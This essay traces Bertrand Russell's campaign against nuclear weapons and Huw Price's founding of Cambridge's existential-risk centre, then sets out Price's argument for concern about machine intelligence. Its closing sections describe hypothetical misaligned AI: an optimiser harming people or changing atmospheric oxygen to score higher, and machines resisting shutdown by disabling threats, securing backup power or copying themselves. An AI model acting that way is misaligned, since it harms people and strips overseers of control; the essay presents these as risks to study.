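# Huw Price on Bertrand Russell's legacy and the case for studying existential risk

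## Russell's campaign against nuclear weapons

The philosopher Huw Price held the Bertrand Russell Professorship at the University of Cambridge from 2011 to 2020 and co-founded the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. He has argued that scholars should take seriously the chance that artificial intelligence and other new technologies will cause a catastrophe for humanity, and he has linked that work to Russell. Bertrand Russell (1872–1970), one of the founders of modern logic and winner of the 1950 Nobel Prize in Literature, spent much of his last twenty-five years warning that nuclear weapons could end the human race.

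Most people in the field use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilisation. Price has defined it in two ways. In a New York Times essay, Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, took existential risks to be, roughly, catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault", because they arise from human technologies. He set aside natural dangers such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, which could also wipe people out, as better studied and arguably smaller. In a later interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he included risks from any cause that realistically threaten to wipe out the species, or to destroy the high-tech civilised life of the past few centuries and send the survivors back to the dark ages. An asteroid strike counts only under the interview's definition. Nuclear war can count under both because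 it is human-made, although a war that wrecked civilisation and left scattered survivors fits the interview's definition better. Russell had both extinction and the collapse of civilisation in mind at different times.

### From the House of Lords to the BBC

Russell had inherited an earldom and with it a seat in the House of Lords, where he spoke only six times in about four decades, as *Russell in the Lords* notes. One of those speeches came on 28 November 1945, less than four months after the destruction of Hiroshima. According to Hansard (1945), the official record of Parliament, he began with some physics. He explained that nuclear energy can be released either by splitting heavy nuclei, as the existing bombs did, or by fusing hydrogen into heavier elements, as happens inside the sun. Fusion would release far more energy, but it needs temperatures like the sun's. Physicists thought an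 exploding atomic bomb reached about that temperature, so an atomic bomb might one day set off a much bigger hydrogen bomb, which is in outline how hydrogen bombs came to work.

Russell concluded from this that making war rare would not be enough, because sooner or later a great war would come and the bombs would be used. He also distrusted treaties against the bomb, since a state planning a war loses more by obeying such a treaty than by breaking it. He thought that only an international body strong enough to fight a great power could safely hold the weapons, and that the new United Nations was not strong enough. If wars continued, he expected civilised mankind to end, leaving "mere remnants" in outlying districts who were too unscientific to build bombs. He said the scientists who had made the bomb had bad consciences about it, and suggested that they might get further with their Russian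 colleagues than politicians could.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who later worked closely with Russell, wrote a tribute for New Humanist's *Russell Remembered* (1972) that quotes Russell's own memory of how the peers responded: everybody applauded, and everybody agreed that this was "a question for their grandchildren". The record shows that the peers who replied took the danger a little more seriously than that. Viscount Maugham, who spoke next, accepted that only the abolition of war would fully remove the threat of the bomb, but he wanted a partial remedy immediately and doubted that anyone could legislate against hydrogen weapons that did not yet exist. Lord Altrincham thought Russell was too relaxed in supposing that the world had ten years to spare.

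Russell's next statements complicate his standing as a model. In the years to 1948 he repeatedly urged the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In a private letter, Russell (1948) wrote that he did not expect the Russians to yield and that war "would be worth while" even if it meant losing western Europe. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, reads the public statements as a conditional form of preventive war, which Russell mostly expected never to have to fight. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, sees them as a threat meant to prevent war. The biographer Ronald Clark, whom Blitz quotes, thought it took "a considerable semantic wiggle" to distinguish such a threat from preventive war.

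Once both powers had exploded hydrogen bombs, Russell gave up on threats. In 1954 an American test at Bikini atoll spread radioactive dust over a Japanese fishing crew outside the area that American experts had believed dangerous. Russell asked the BBC for airtime. According to the introduction to the talk in *Man's Peril* (2003), Andrew Bone's edition of Russell's papers, a producer then proposed three speakers from three generations, including Russell and the runner Roger Bannister. Russell replied that he had in mind "an exceedingly solemn appeal to mankind" and that the BBC would have no difficulty finding some other old man. The BBC gave way, and he spoke alone on 23 December 1954, straight after the nine o'clock news, to between six and seven million people.

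Russell reused most of the talk in the Manifesto a few months later, but left out its practical proposal. He had compared the two blocs to duellists, each of whom may want to call off the fight but cannot say so for fear of looking a coward. In a duel, friends of both men can suggest terms that both accept at the same moment. Russell wanted neutral countries to take this role by appointing experts to report on what a hydrogen-bomb war would do to neutrals as well as belligerents, and then asking each great power whether it agreed with the findings. He did not get this commission, but he received what he called an avalanche of letters. According to Bone's edition, that response helped push him on to his next initiative.

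### The argument of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Russell soon changed the plan from a neutral commission to a declaration by a few eminent scientists of different nationalities and politics. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, which draws on his archive, recounts that he drafted it so that people on both sides of the Iron Curtain could sign it. Albert Einstein signed shortly before his death on 18 April 1955. Russell released the text at a press conference in Caxton Hall, London, on 9 July. The eleven signatories were Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Einstein, Leopold Infeld, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling, Cecil Powell, Rotblat, Russell and Hideki Yukawa. Blitz (2000) points out that, of the nine scientists besides Einstein, all but Infeld had won a Nobel Prize or later did.

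*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) warned a public that still thought of nuclear war as the loss of cities that fallout could kill everyone. One hydrogen bomb could obliterate London, New York or Moscow, but the signatories called that one of the "minor disasters", because the world might recover from it within a few centuries. They were more worried about the radioactive particles that a bomb throws into the upper air when it explodes near the ground or under water. These particles fall slowly as a deadly dust or rain, over a far wider area than anyone had supposed. If a war used many such bombs, the signatories feared universal death, quick for a minority and slow for everyone else.

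Nobody could say how far the particles would spread. According to the signatories, none of the experts would say that the worst was certain, but they did say that it was possible and that no one could be sure it would not happen. The experts' opinions seemed to depend on how much they knew rather than on their politics, and the signatories reported that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

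This part of the text has the weakest support. The signatories present it as the result of their own inquiries but cite no survey and name no one. The broadcast had at least quoted people, but they were two air force commanders, Sir John Slessor and Sir Philip Joubert, and a physiologist, Lord Adrian. Russell also had a quotation from a nuclear physicist, Otto Frisch, but left it out. Frisch had said only that the atmosphere "may" become harmful to living things if many hydrogen bombs went off. The Manifesto drops the quotations and relies on the authority of its signatories. That was an improvement, since they included nuclear physicists and the geneticist Muller, who had won his Nobel Prize for work on what radiation does to genes.

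Russell also toned down the claims from his radio broadcast in the Manifesto. He had told listeners that a hydrogen-bomb war was "quite likely" to end the human race, while the Manifesto says that it "might quite possibly" do so. The new bomb is 25,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb in the broadcast text, but 2,500 times as powerful in the Manifesto. In the wording preserved in McMaster University's *Man's Peril*, the talk ended by warning people who could not forget their quarrels that "nothing lies before you but universal death", which in the Manifesto became "the risk of universal death". The Manifesto's argument therefore doesn't require readers to believe that extinction is probable. They need only accept that it is possible, that nobody can rule it out, and that, as the signatories put it, none of us can desire the disappearance of our species.

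The signatories say they are speaking as members of the species "whose continued existence is in doubt", and not for any nation, continent or creed. They admit that most of them are not neutral in feeling, but they argue that a war would now be a disaster for all parties, so it no longer makes sense to ask how one's own group could win it. A person with strong views about communism can accept this without giving up those views. Critics at the time, including scientists who had refused to sign, doubted that the conflict between the blocs could be set aside so easily.

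The Russell–Einstein Manifesto then calls on humanity to renounce war, since the alternative is to put an end to itself. Banning the weapons would not be enough. Whatever two states had promised in peacetime, both would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as fighting broke out, because a side that made them would beat a side that did not. Russell had made much the same argument to the Lords in 1945. Unlike the broadcast, the manifesto welcomes nuclear disarmament as a first step. Any East–West agreement would lower tension, and if each side trusted the other to have carried it out, neither would need to fear a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. Two of the eleven signatories attached reservations. Muller insisted that all armaments be reduced together and in balance. Joliot-Curie wanted mankind to renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", which presumably left room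 for wars that are not between states, and he wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be agreed by all.

The Earl of Perth, who spoke just before Russell in the 1945 debate, had described a third possibility. He had heard that in the old Texas saloons everyone was extremely polite because every man carried a gun and shot well, and he suggested that nations with atomic bombs might behave the same way. Perth thought this too big a risk to take, but the great powers settled for something close to it: they kept the weapons and relied on fear of retaliation. The signatories do not discuss this possibility. Humanity's survival since 1955 is evidence against the idea that it had only two options, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the danger was real, because a bad gamble can still succeed. In the same set of interviews for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh,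 then CSER's executive director, illustrated this point with examples of someone loading the wrong training tape into a computer and a flock of geese being mistaken for incoming missiles.

Despite the talk of abolishing war, the signatories made fairly modest requests. They called on scientists to meet and assess the danger, and proposed a resolution for the meeting to adopt. The resolution urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully.

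### Pugwash and the later protests

The conference took two years to arrange. A Soviet delegation came to a preliminary meeting in London in August 1955, but Russell, Rotblat and Powell then struggled to organize a conference that neither bloc could dismiss as the other's front. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton finally offered his retreat at Pugwash in Nova Scotia, where twenty-two participants met in July 1957. By McMaster University's count, seven were American, three Soviet and three Japanese, with two each from Britain and Canada and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. They split into working groups on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibilities of scientists. Russell did not attend, though he agreed to chair the committee that kept the meetings going. He thought the committee papers mattered less than that eminent men from both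 sides had met unofficially and without haggling.

The effect of the Pugwash conferences is hard to measure. According to the McMaster account, they played a crucial role in negotiating the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in 1995 the movement shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat. Rotblat wrote in 1972 that nobody could determine the effect with scientific precision, but he thought it quite likely that reduced tension had helped the world to survive and that the conferences had contributed to it.

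Russell's part in Pugwash soon became peripheral because he had turned to mass protest. He devoted himself to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and later to civil disobedience. He also wrote directly to heads of government, and exchanged public letters with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. His view of who or what was to blame changed over time. In the late 1940s he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle to peace, and by the mid-1950s he saw the obstacle as the arms race between the superpowers. By the mid-1960s, according to Blitz, he blamed the United States, and he organised an international tribunal to condemn its war in Vietnam. He had promised in 1955 to say no word that would appeal to one group rather than another, but he kept to that rule for only part of his campaign.

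### The chair that carries his name

Cambridge founded the professorship in 1896 as a chair of mental philosophy and logic. Exeter College's *Visiting Fellow named Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge University* (2020) lists eight holders before Price, not including Russell: James Ward, G. E. Moore, Ludwig Wittgenstein, G. H. von Wright, John Wisdom, Elizabeth Anscombe, D. H. Mellor and Simon Blackburn. The chair took Russell's name in 2010, when more than eighty donors, with Trinity College among the most generous, endowed it in perpetuity, according to *A Fair Go*, a University of Cambridge profile of Price on his retirement.

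In July 2010, the Cambridge University Reporter's *Bertrand Russell Professorship of Philosophy* invited applications from anyone working in the general field of philosophy, so candidates did not need an interest in Russell's politics. Price took up the chair in 2011, when Blackburn retired, and held it until Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science and medicine, succeeded him on 1 October 2020.

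## How Price connects Russell's example with existential risk

Price gave his inaugural lecture in the Russell chair on 1 November 2012, the month in which he, Rees and Tallinn founded CSER. The lecture was largely about Russell's work on causation rather than his campaign against the bomb. In *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, Price celebrated the centenary of "On the Notion of Cause", in which Russell wrote that the law of causality survives, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly suppose that it does no harm. Price called this paper the only piece of Russell's philosophical work that connects directly with his own.

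Price makes the connection through a technical point about causation. We take causes to come before their effects, but Russell found no basis in fundamental physics for this difference between past and future. He attributed it to our remembering the past and not the future. Price agreed that the difference comes from us but doubted that memory could explain it, since we have forgotten most of the past and can predict some future events, such as eclipses. He preferred an answer that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched in 1929, that the difference comes from our position as agents, because when we deliberate, we treat our own choices as open and trace their consequences forward in time.

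Price also wondered what harm Russell thought the monarchy did. In *Calling Attention to Elephants*, Price (2024) recalled looking for an answer elsewhere in Russell's writings, including the surviving letters, and not finding one. He suggested in the lecture, "a bit cheekily", that the harm lay in conscripting royal children for public office. Price's research on Russell's politics was therefore about the monarchy, and his known remarks on Russell's nuclear work amount to a few sentences.

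### What Price said about the nuclear campaign

In his New York Times essay of January 2013, Price mentioned that his chair was named after Russell, who had spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear war, "another kind of technological risk". He then wrote that he had seen a "useful, interesting and appropriate role" for himself in bringing Tallinn and Rees together. Readers may take "appropriate" as a reference to Russell, though Price did not say so explicitly.

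Price made the link explicit seven years later in "Two Projects from 2012", a farewell article for the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's *Philosophy at Cambridge* (2020). He wrote that introducing the two men had seemed "a fitting role for the new Bertrand Russell Professor", because Russell had devoted his last two decades to making it less likely that a nuclear war would wipe out humanity. This is his clearest statement of the link. According to the University of Cambridge profile from the same year, Price most admires Russell's work for nuclear disarmament, and his own recent career reflects it. That is the profile writer's wording, and Price may have put it differently.

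It is hard to tell how much Russell's example influenced Price in 2011. In the earliest account of the project, an interview from the first half of 2012 (the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's *Tim Crane and Huw Price Interview Transcription*), Price describes meeting Tallinn without mentioning Russell, and says that the project draws in some sense on his own background in the philosophy of time. He leaves Russell out of the founding story again in his 2024 essay. The evidence that he had Russell in mind from the start is therefore his own later recollection, which may well be accurate. Even in that version, Price got the idea from a conversation with Tallinn, and Russell's example only made the job seem fitting.

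Price does not mention the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in the New York Times essay, the farewell article or the Crane interview. In *Episode 61* of the podcast Keep Talking, Riley lists the subjects of a conversation with Price, including CSER's founding and a near-existential event in 1962, but not Russell or the Manifesto. The interviewer for the Templeton World Charity Foundation brought up the atomic bomb himself and asked how to instil wider values in people who build technology. Price replied that technologists are people as well as scientists, and that a laboratory which behaves badly should expect some stigma. The first point is close to the Manifesto's appeal to readers as human beings, but Price did not make the connection. A point-by-point comparison of the Manifesto with his work on AI would go beyond what he wrote in these pieces.

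### From a taxi to a research centre

Price met Tallinn on his way from Sydney to Cambridge in 2011, at a conference that began on a cruise ship in Norway. Three days later they shared a taxi in Copenhagen, and Price asked what someone does after inventing Skype. Tallinn answered that he spent much of his time persuading others to think about the risks of AI. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard such ideas before, but he had never met anyone who took them so seriously, least of all someone with a career in software. He did not come to share Tallinn's pessimism, but he wanted to hear more.

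He had the chance two weeks later, when he was lecturing in Helsinki. The best way from there to Cambridge was a flight from Jaan Tallinn's home town, so the two men continued their conversation in Estonia. By then Price had thought of Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society who had been writing for years about the dangers of modern technology, especially biotechnology. Rees was also Master of Trinity College, where Price was about to become a fellow. Price offered to act as a "catalyst" between Tallinn and Rees and their circles.

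With Rees's encouragement, Price brought Tallinn to Cambridge in February 2012 to give a public lecture for the university's Centre for Science and Policy. He recalls that some of the organisers worried the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series. By the time of the Crane interview that spring, the founders had an advisory board and were looking for money, and by the summer they had agreed on a name.

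They decided to concentrate on new technologies because, as Price's farewell article explains, the dangers there were changing quickly and hardly any researchers were studying them. This left Russell's own cause, preventing nuclear war, at the edge of the centre's work. Price told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that nuclear war was a very serious danger, citing research suggesting that even a small exchange might bring on a nuclear winter, but said that CSER had not been "centrally concerned" with it. He followed Russell's example as a philosopher working against extinction, but chose which threat to work on by asking where more research was most needed.

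### The philosopher as an organiser

Price has repeatedly said that he is not an expert on AI or any of the other sciences that CSER deals with. He told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that he saw himself as an "enabler" and his work as "academic engineering", by which he meant building the communities of researchers that these problems will need. He wanted these communities to connect horizontally across academic disciplines, so that a lawyer and a biologist at CSER might work on the same question, and vertically, up to governments and down to technology companies.

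Price wanted so many people involved because AI raises a question of aims as well as safety. With a self-driving car, he said, we know we want to get safely from A to B. With AI in general we also want safety, but "we don't know where B is". Since the choice will affect everybody, he thought everybody should be involved in thinking about it.

This job doesn't obviously require a philosopher, since any well-connected academic could have introduced Tallinn to Rees. Price's best evidence that philosophers make a special contribution is his remark in the Crane interview that graduate students from some of the top philosophy departments were already spending much of their time on these issues. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study that the university submitted for a national assessment of research, also credits the centre's philosophers with work on what we owe to future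 generations and on how science rewards or discourages creativity.

By 2020 CSER had almost twenty researchers and had run two international conferences and more than 35 expert workshops. Its staff had worked with members of both Houses of Parliament to set up a cross-party group on future generations. In 2015 Price also led the bid that won £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. The case study also credits CSER with increasing attention to existential risk among governments and AI businesses. Universities write these documents to win credit for their influence, so that broader claim deserves some caution. Price told the university's profile writer he regretted that this work had taken him away from the philosophy faculty and from the subject that had been his life's work.

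Russell was in a similar position in 1955, since he was not a nuclear physicist and needed people who were. But he was one of the most famous men in Britain and used his fame to speak directly to the public, while Price worked mostly by bringing other people together.

### How far the nuclear parallel holds

By 1955, the year of the Manifesto, both superpowers had exploded hydrogen bombs, whereas Price was warning about machines that nobody had yet built. In the Templeton interview, given around 2017, he said that AI was nowhere near human-like general intelligence, and that the risk was very hard to judge because one first had to predict how powerful the technology would become. His position is closer to Russell's in his 1945 speech to the Lords, when the hydrogen bomb was only a physicists' conjecture. Viscount Maugham's doubts about legislating against weapons that did not yet exist would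 apply to advanced AI too. Russell was proved right about the bomb within ten years, but one good forecast about physics is little evidence for the reliability of forecasts about machine intelligence. The gap between the warnings and the existing technology has narrowed since Price spoke. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards.

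The parallel is weakest on benefits. The Manifesto's signatories could ask the world to renounce war because they thought no side could gain from it. Nobody would gain from an AI catastrophe either, but many people expect to gain from AI. Price himself looks forward to much better health care and to cities without rows of parked cars. He thinks the possible results of AI form a U-shaped curve, with utopia at one end, dystopia at the other and not much in between. If that is right, renouncing AI means giving up the good end too, and Price talks about steering it instead. The contrast is one of degree, because governments also saw a benefit in the bomb, which they believed deterred attack. But the benefits of AI also go to companies and their customers, and Price expected regulation to be difficult partly because large firms were doing very well out of AI.

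The Manifesto's premise that none of us can desire the disappearance of our species has a related problem. Price told the Templeton interviewer that "extinction" covers several possibilities with AI. Humanity might die out and leave no successor. People might gradually merge with their technology until nobody purely biological remained, or machines with the qualities we value in ourselves might replace us as our children "in some metaphorical sense". He said that one might worry about all of these or none of them, or draw a line somewhere. A warning that everyone could sign would have to specify where the line is or cover only the outcomes that nobody wants.

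The signatories of 1955 presented the best-informed experts as sharing a gloomy view, though they had no survey to show it. Price does not claim that experts on AI agree. He told the Templeton interviewer that some technologists expected general intelligence in about thirty years, while Margaret Boden, a pioneer of cognitive science and a supporter of both his centres, thought it unlikely in this century or the next. People who worried about technology also disagreed about what to worry about. Price mentions a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria most and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched. The dispute later became public, and Price (2023) quotes a Washington Post article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

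Price gets around the disagreement by asking what we should be doing now if the people who say thirty years are right. If they turn out to be wrong, we will merely have prepared too early. This argument doesn't depend on the experts agreeing, which is an advantage over the Manifesto's appeal to authority. It does assume that preparing early takes fairly little effort, and setting up a research centre takes much less than abolishing war.

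Russell read out his statement at a press conference and hoped that the public would pressure governments. CSER's founders instead set up an institute that publishes papers, runs workshops and advises officials. In form, it looks much more like Pugwash, which held unofficial meetings of scientists from rival blocs. Price wrote in 2020 that much of his time went into encouraging cooperation between AI institutes in different countries, "especially China".

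Price came closest to Russell's political concerns when the Templeton interviewer asked what society should do now. He wanted governments and technologists to have mechanisms and some understanding in place before the development of general intelligence could become a disastrous competition. If it might arrive in about thirty years, he said, this was as serious as negotiating about nuclear arms, "if not more so". He wanted people to recognize, the sooner the better, that such negotiations would one day be needed, though he did not propose a treaty.

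### The Manifesto as a model for AI since 2025

The Manifesto's seventieth anniversary was at first an occasion to talk about nuclear weapons. According to Pugwash's *Event*, 150 scientists, politicians and members of the public met at the Royal Society in July 2025, heard a reading of the Manifesto and discussed how to revive arms control. Participants also raised new technology as another reason for states to talk to each other.

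A week later, about twenty Nobel laureates and sixty nuclear experts met in Chicago. Their declaration (Nobel Laureate Assembly, 2025) closes with the Manifesto's plea to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". They called the risks of AI unprecedented, but gave AI one paragraph in a document about nuclear war. In that paragraph, they specifically asked for firmer human control over nuclear weapons and more time for leaders to decide whether to use force.

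AI became a central concern in July 2026, when a second assembly met at the papal villas in Castel Gandolfo. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, counts more than 200 participants, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Pugwash, which helped to organise the assembly, describes the parallels with the dawn of the nuclear age as "stark" in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). In the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also known as the Rome Declaration, the participants wrote that the world had missed a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons. They warned of "an equally dangerous AI race" and ended with the same line from the Manifesto.

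People have now used the Manifesto as a model for warning about AI, though always together with nuclear weapons. Neither assembly's declaration mentions Price. The Rome participants adapted the model where the parallel is weakest, by asking for AI's benefits to be shared and its useful applications promoted. They also wanted governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible, and opposed letting AI systems improve themselves automatically unless people can monitor and halt them. They proposed verification but did not explain what a state should do if it catches a rival cheating, which is the sort of difficulty Russell had raised about banning the bomb.

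Two weeks after the assembly, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published a statement of their own, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. Clarke calls this request vague.

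## Price's case for studying the risks of machine intelligence

In the New York Times essay of January 2013, Price explained why he worried about machine intelligence. He was less pessimistic than Tallinn, but he thought humanity was nearing one of the most significant moments in its history, "the point at which intelligence escapes the constraints of biology". He saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through it in reasonable shape.

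### Three premises and a modest conclusion

Price's first premise is that biological constraints and accidents gave human intelligence its level and general shape. The brain had to fit through a mammalian birth canal, survive in an animal that moves around a dangerous world, and run on the energy in that animal's food. It also had to evolve by mutation and selection from whatever already existed. Price put the energy budget at roughly 1,000 calories a day. *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene*, his later essay for the magazine Aeon, gives a tighter limit of 20 watts, or about 410 calories a day. Engineers building a machine that fills a warehouse and draws on a power station face none of these constraints.

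The second premise is that this accidental endowment is nonetheless essential to us. Price compared it to Mount Fuji, where people have lived for hundreds of generations. Its height stands for the intelligence that lets us dominate other species, and its distinctive shape is tied to our sense of what it is to be human. The two could change separately. Machines might overtake us without changing human nature, or people might keep their dominance but alter their own minds so much that they were no longer recognisably human.

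The third premise is that technology will probably let us bypass the biological constraints, either by altering our own minds or by building machines with comparable capabilities. Price called this "artificial vulcanism", since it could reshape our mountain or raise higher ones beside it. By the time of his interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he seemed fairly relaxed about altering our own minds. He expected direct links between brains and computers quite soon, and said that people typically like where such enhancements take them. His later case for concern is therefore mostly about machines.

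If all three premises are true, technology will change the one thing that has stayed fixed throughout human history. Price concluded that there is cause for concern, though not that the change would be a disaster. He thought it sensible to consider what happens if intelligence escapes from the head and whether we can do anything to favour good outcomes over bad ones. In the interview he recalled a joke by I. J. Good, the statistician who worked with Alan Turing during the war. Good said an ultra-intelligent machine would be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

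The premises give reason for concern only if we lack reassurance, and a critic could object that nobody had compelling grounds for confidence about the printing press either. Price did not discuss this example, but the second premise suggests an answer. Printing changed what people knew but not their brains, so the people who had to cope with its effects were still the most capable creatures around.

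### Objections to the third premise

Price expected people to object mostly to the claim that machines are likely to match or exceed human intelligence at some point. Some critics say the claim is unclear because nobody knows what intelligence is. Price replied as a pragmatist that we should ask what intelligence does. Humans control their environment much better than any other species, so the question is whether machines might do that better still. He thought it would be hard to revive the objection by quibbling over the word "control", because machines already control things such as cars, in some sense. When people asked how he could found a centre for the future of intelligence without defining "intelligence", he similarly answered that they could look at all the things humans can do that even gorillas and chimpanzees cannot.

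The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use much the same test but reach a different conclusion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that power is what matters, and they define it as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge, tools and technology. If they are right, Price's second premise overstates biology's role in our success.

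Price had partly allowed for this. He noted that cultural inheritance may have played a role, and that our control over nature has recently improved greatly while our biology has hardly changed. The two accounts also explain different things. Our brains help to explain why humans rather than gorillas developed technology, and technology explains why we can alter the climate when our ancestors could not. The main disagreement is about the future of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool, and see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people using it. Price worried about machines that pursue goals in ways nobody intended, with enough power that people could not easily stop them. His third premise covers only machines with comparable capabilities, so someone could accept it and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor.

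Other critics believe that human minds differ fundamentally from computers. Price was willing to suppose that they do, and that no computer will ever write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. He asked why a machine without those gifts could not control the planet more effectively than we do. Nobody expects an automated furniture factory to do philosophy, but it could still be dangerous if it worked out that it could make far more furniture by seizing resources we need to survive. In the Templeton interview, he added the example of corporations, which consider options and make choices without being conscious. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open whether the missing abilities include some that control requires, such as good judgement in unfamiliar situations. A critic would have to argue separately that they do.

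In 2013, critics could also point to AI's poor record. Price gave a two-part answer, also aimed at those who believed in a fundamental difference. The first part, his "blow to the head", is that the brain shows intelligence is physically possible. He argued that "the glop inside our skulls" is mostly responsible for our intelligence, and that anyone who understood how it works would know in principle how to replicate it artificially. He admitted that biology might have reached some fundamental maximum, or that the brain might be too hard to understand. AI has since advanced without anyone understanding the brain in detail, a possibility that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, interviewed alongside Price, compared to flight, since an aeroplane doesn't work the way a bird's wings do.

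In the second part, the "blow from below", Price asks how far up the mountain the critics think AI could climb, and whether a machine could do what our fish-like ancestors did, or the early mammals. Wherever the critics draw the line, they must say what biology did next that no machine could do. Price had no idea what that might be.

This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible. It is less effective against someone who thinks it is merely a long way off, because the difficulty might be spread over many steps, each of which is possible. Machines have also not followed evolution's route to intelligence. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. At the time of this forecast, AI had already helped to settle a famous problem in mathematics.

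### The third premise in 2026

That problem was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, then ran the proof through several independent checkers. They certified it the next day.

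After this, nobody can reasonably dismiss the third premise by pointing to AI's poor record. The proof also gives some support to the first premise, since a system free of the brain's limits on size and energy helped to solve a problem that human mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. But Alpöge and Claude worked together, so the proof does not clearly show what a machine can do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call it an example of a person achieving more with a powerful tool, though the tool apparently did most of the work at the end.

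Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asks whether the result is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The result can only be a partial warning by Price's test, because proving a theorem does not involve controlling the environment. A proof in Lean is also unusually easy to check, even for people who cannot follow it. Golden quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who expected the computer check to satisfy him but did not yet understand why the theorem was true.

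Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When AI agents attempted open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected their papers. Kapoor and his co-authors expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials that take years. They also ask whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient, and how to rethink the institutions that regulate it.

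This is a serious challenge to anyone who expects sudden upheaval. It weakens Price's case less, because his third premise doesn't specify a date. If change comes slowly, there is more time for the preparation he wanted. There may also be less need to prepare for machines escaping human control, if institutions keep control of important decisions throughout. Whether they will depends on politics and business as much as technology, and a computer-checked proof is not evidence either way.

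The shortest estimate of timing that Price mentioned in his interview was about thirty years, and some later forecasts are shorter. Patel reports that Erdil sees around a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Even Erdil, the more cautious of the two, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, a few years earlier than Price's shortest estimate implied.

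### Machines that do what they were told

The three premises do not explain why a more capable machine would harm anyone, so Price turned to the much older idea of a wish that goes wrong. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and realized when he tried to eat that he should have been more precise. When the Templeton World Charity Foundation interviewer asked how machines could destroy us if we program them and are in charge, Price imagined a machine whose job is to make a city run efficiently. It finds that getting rid of the people clogging up the city's public spaces is a very good solution, and it reaches this solution through efficient planning, without malice.

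Price also gave a more technical version, which he attributed to people working in AI. An AI is, in effect, a machine that maximises a mathematical function of many variables. Its designers specify the variables they have thought of, but the machine may be able to get a higher score by changing one they left out because it seemed too obvious to mention, such as the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere. More powerful machines can find more ways to do this, so the same small mistake in the goal becomes more dangerous as the technology improves.

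Switching the machine off may not solve the problem. Price borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. A robot whose job is to keep a floor clean will steer around a hole, because it cannot clean the floor from the bottom of the hole. For the same reason, it will disable a dog that threatens to unplug it. A machine in charge of a large piece of infrastructure could protect itself by arranging another power supply or keeping copies of itself elsewhere. A goal and the ability to recognize obstacles to it are enough to produce this behavior, even without a survival instinct.

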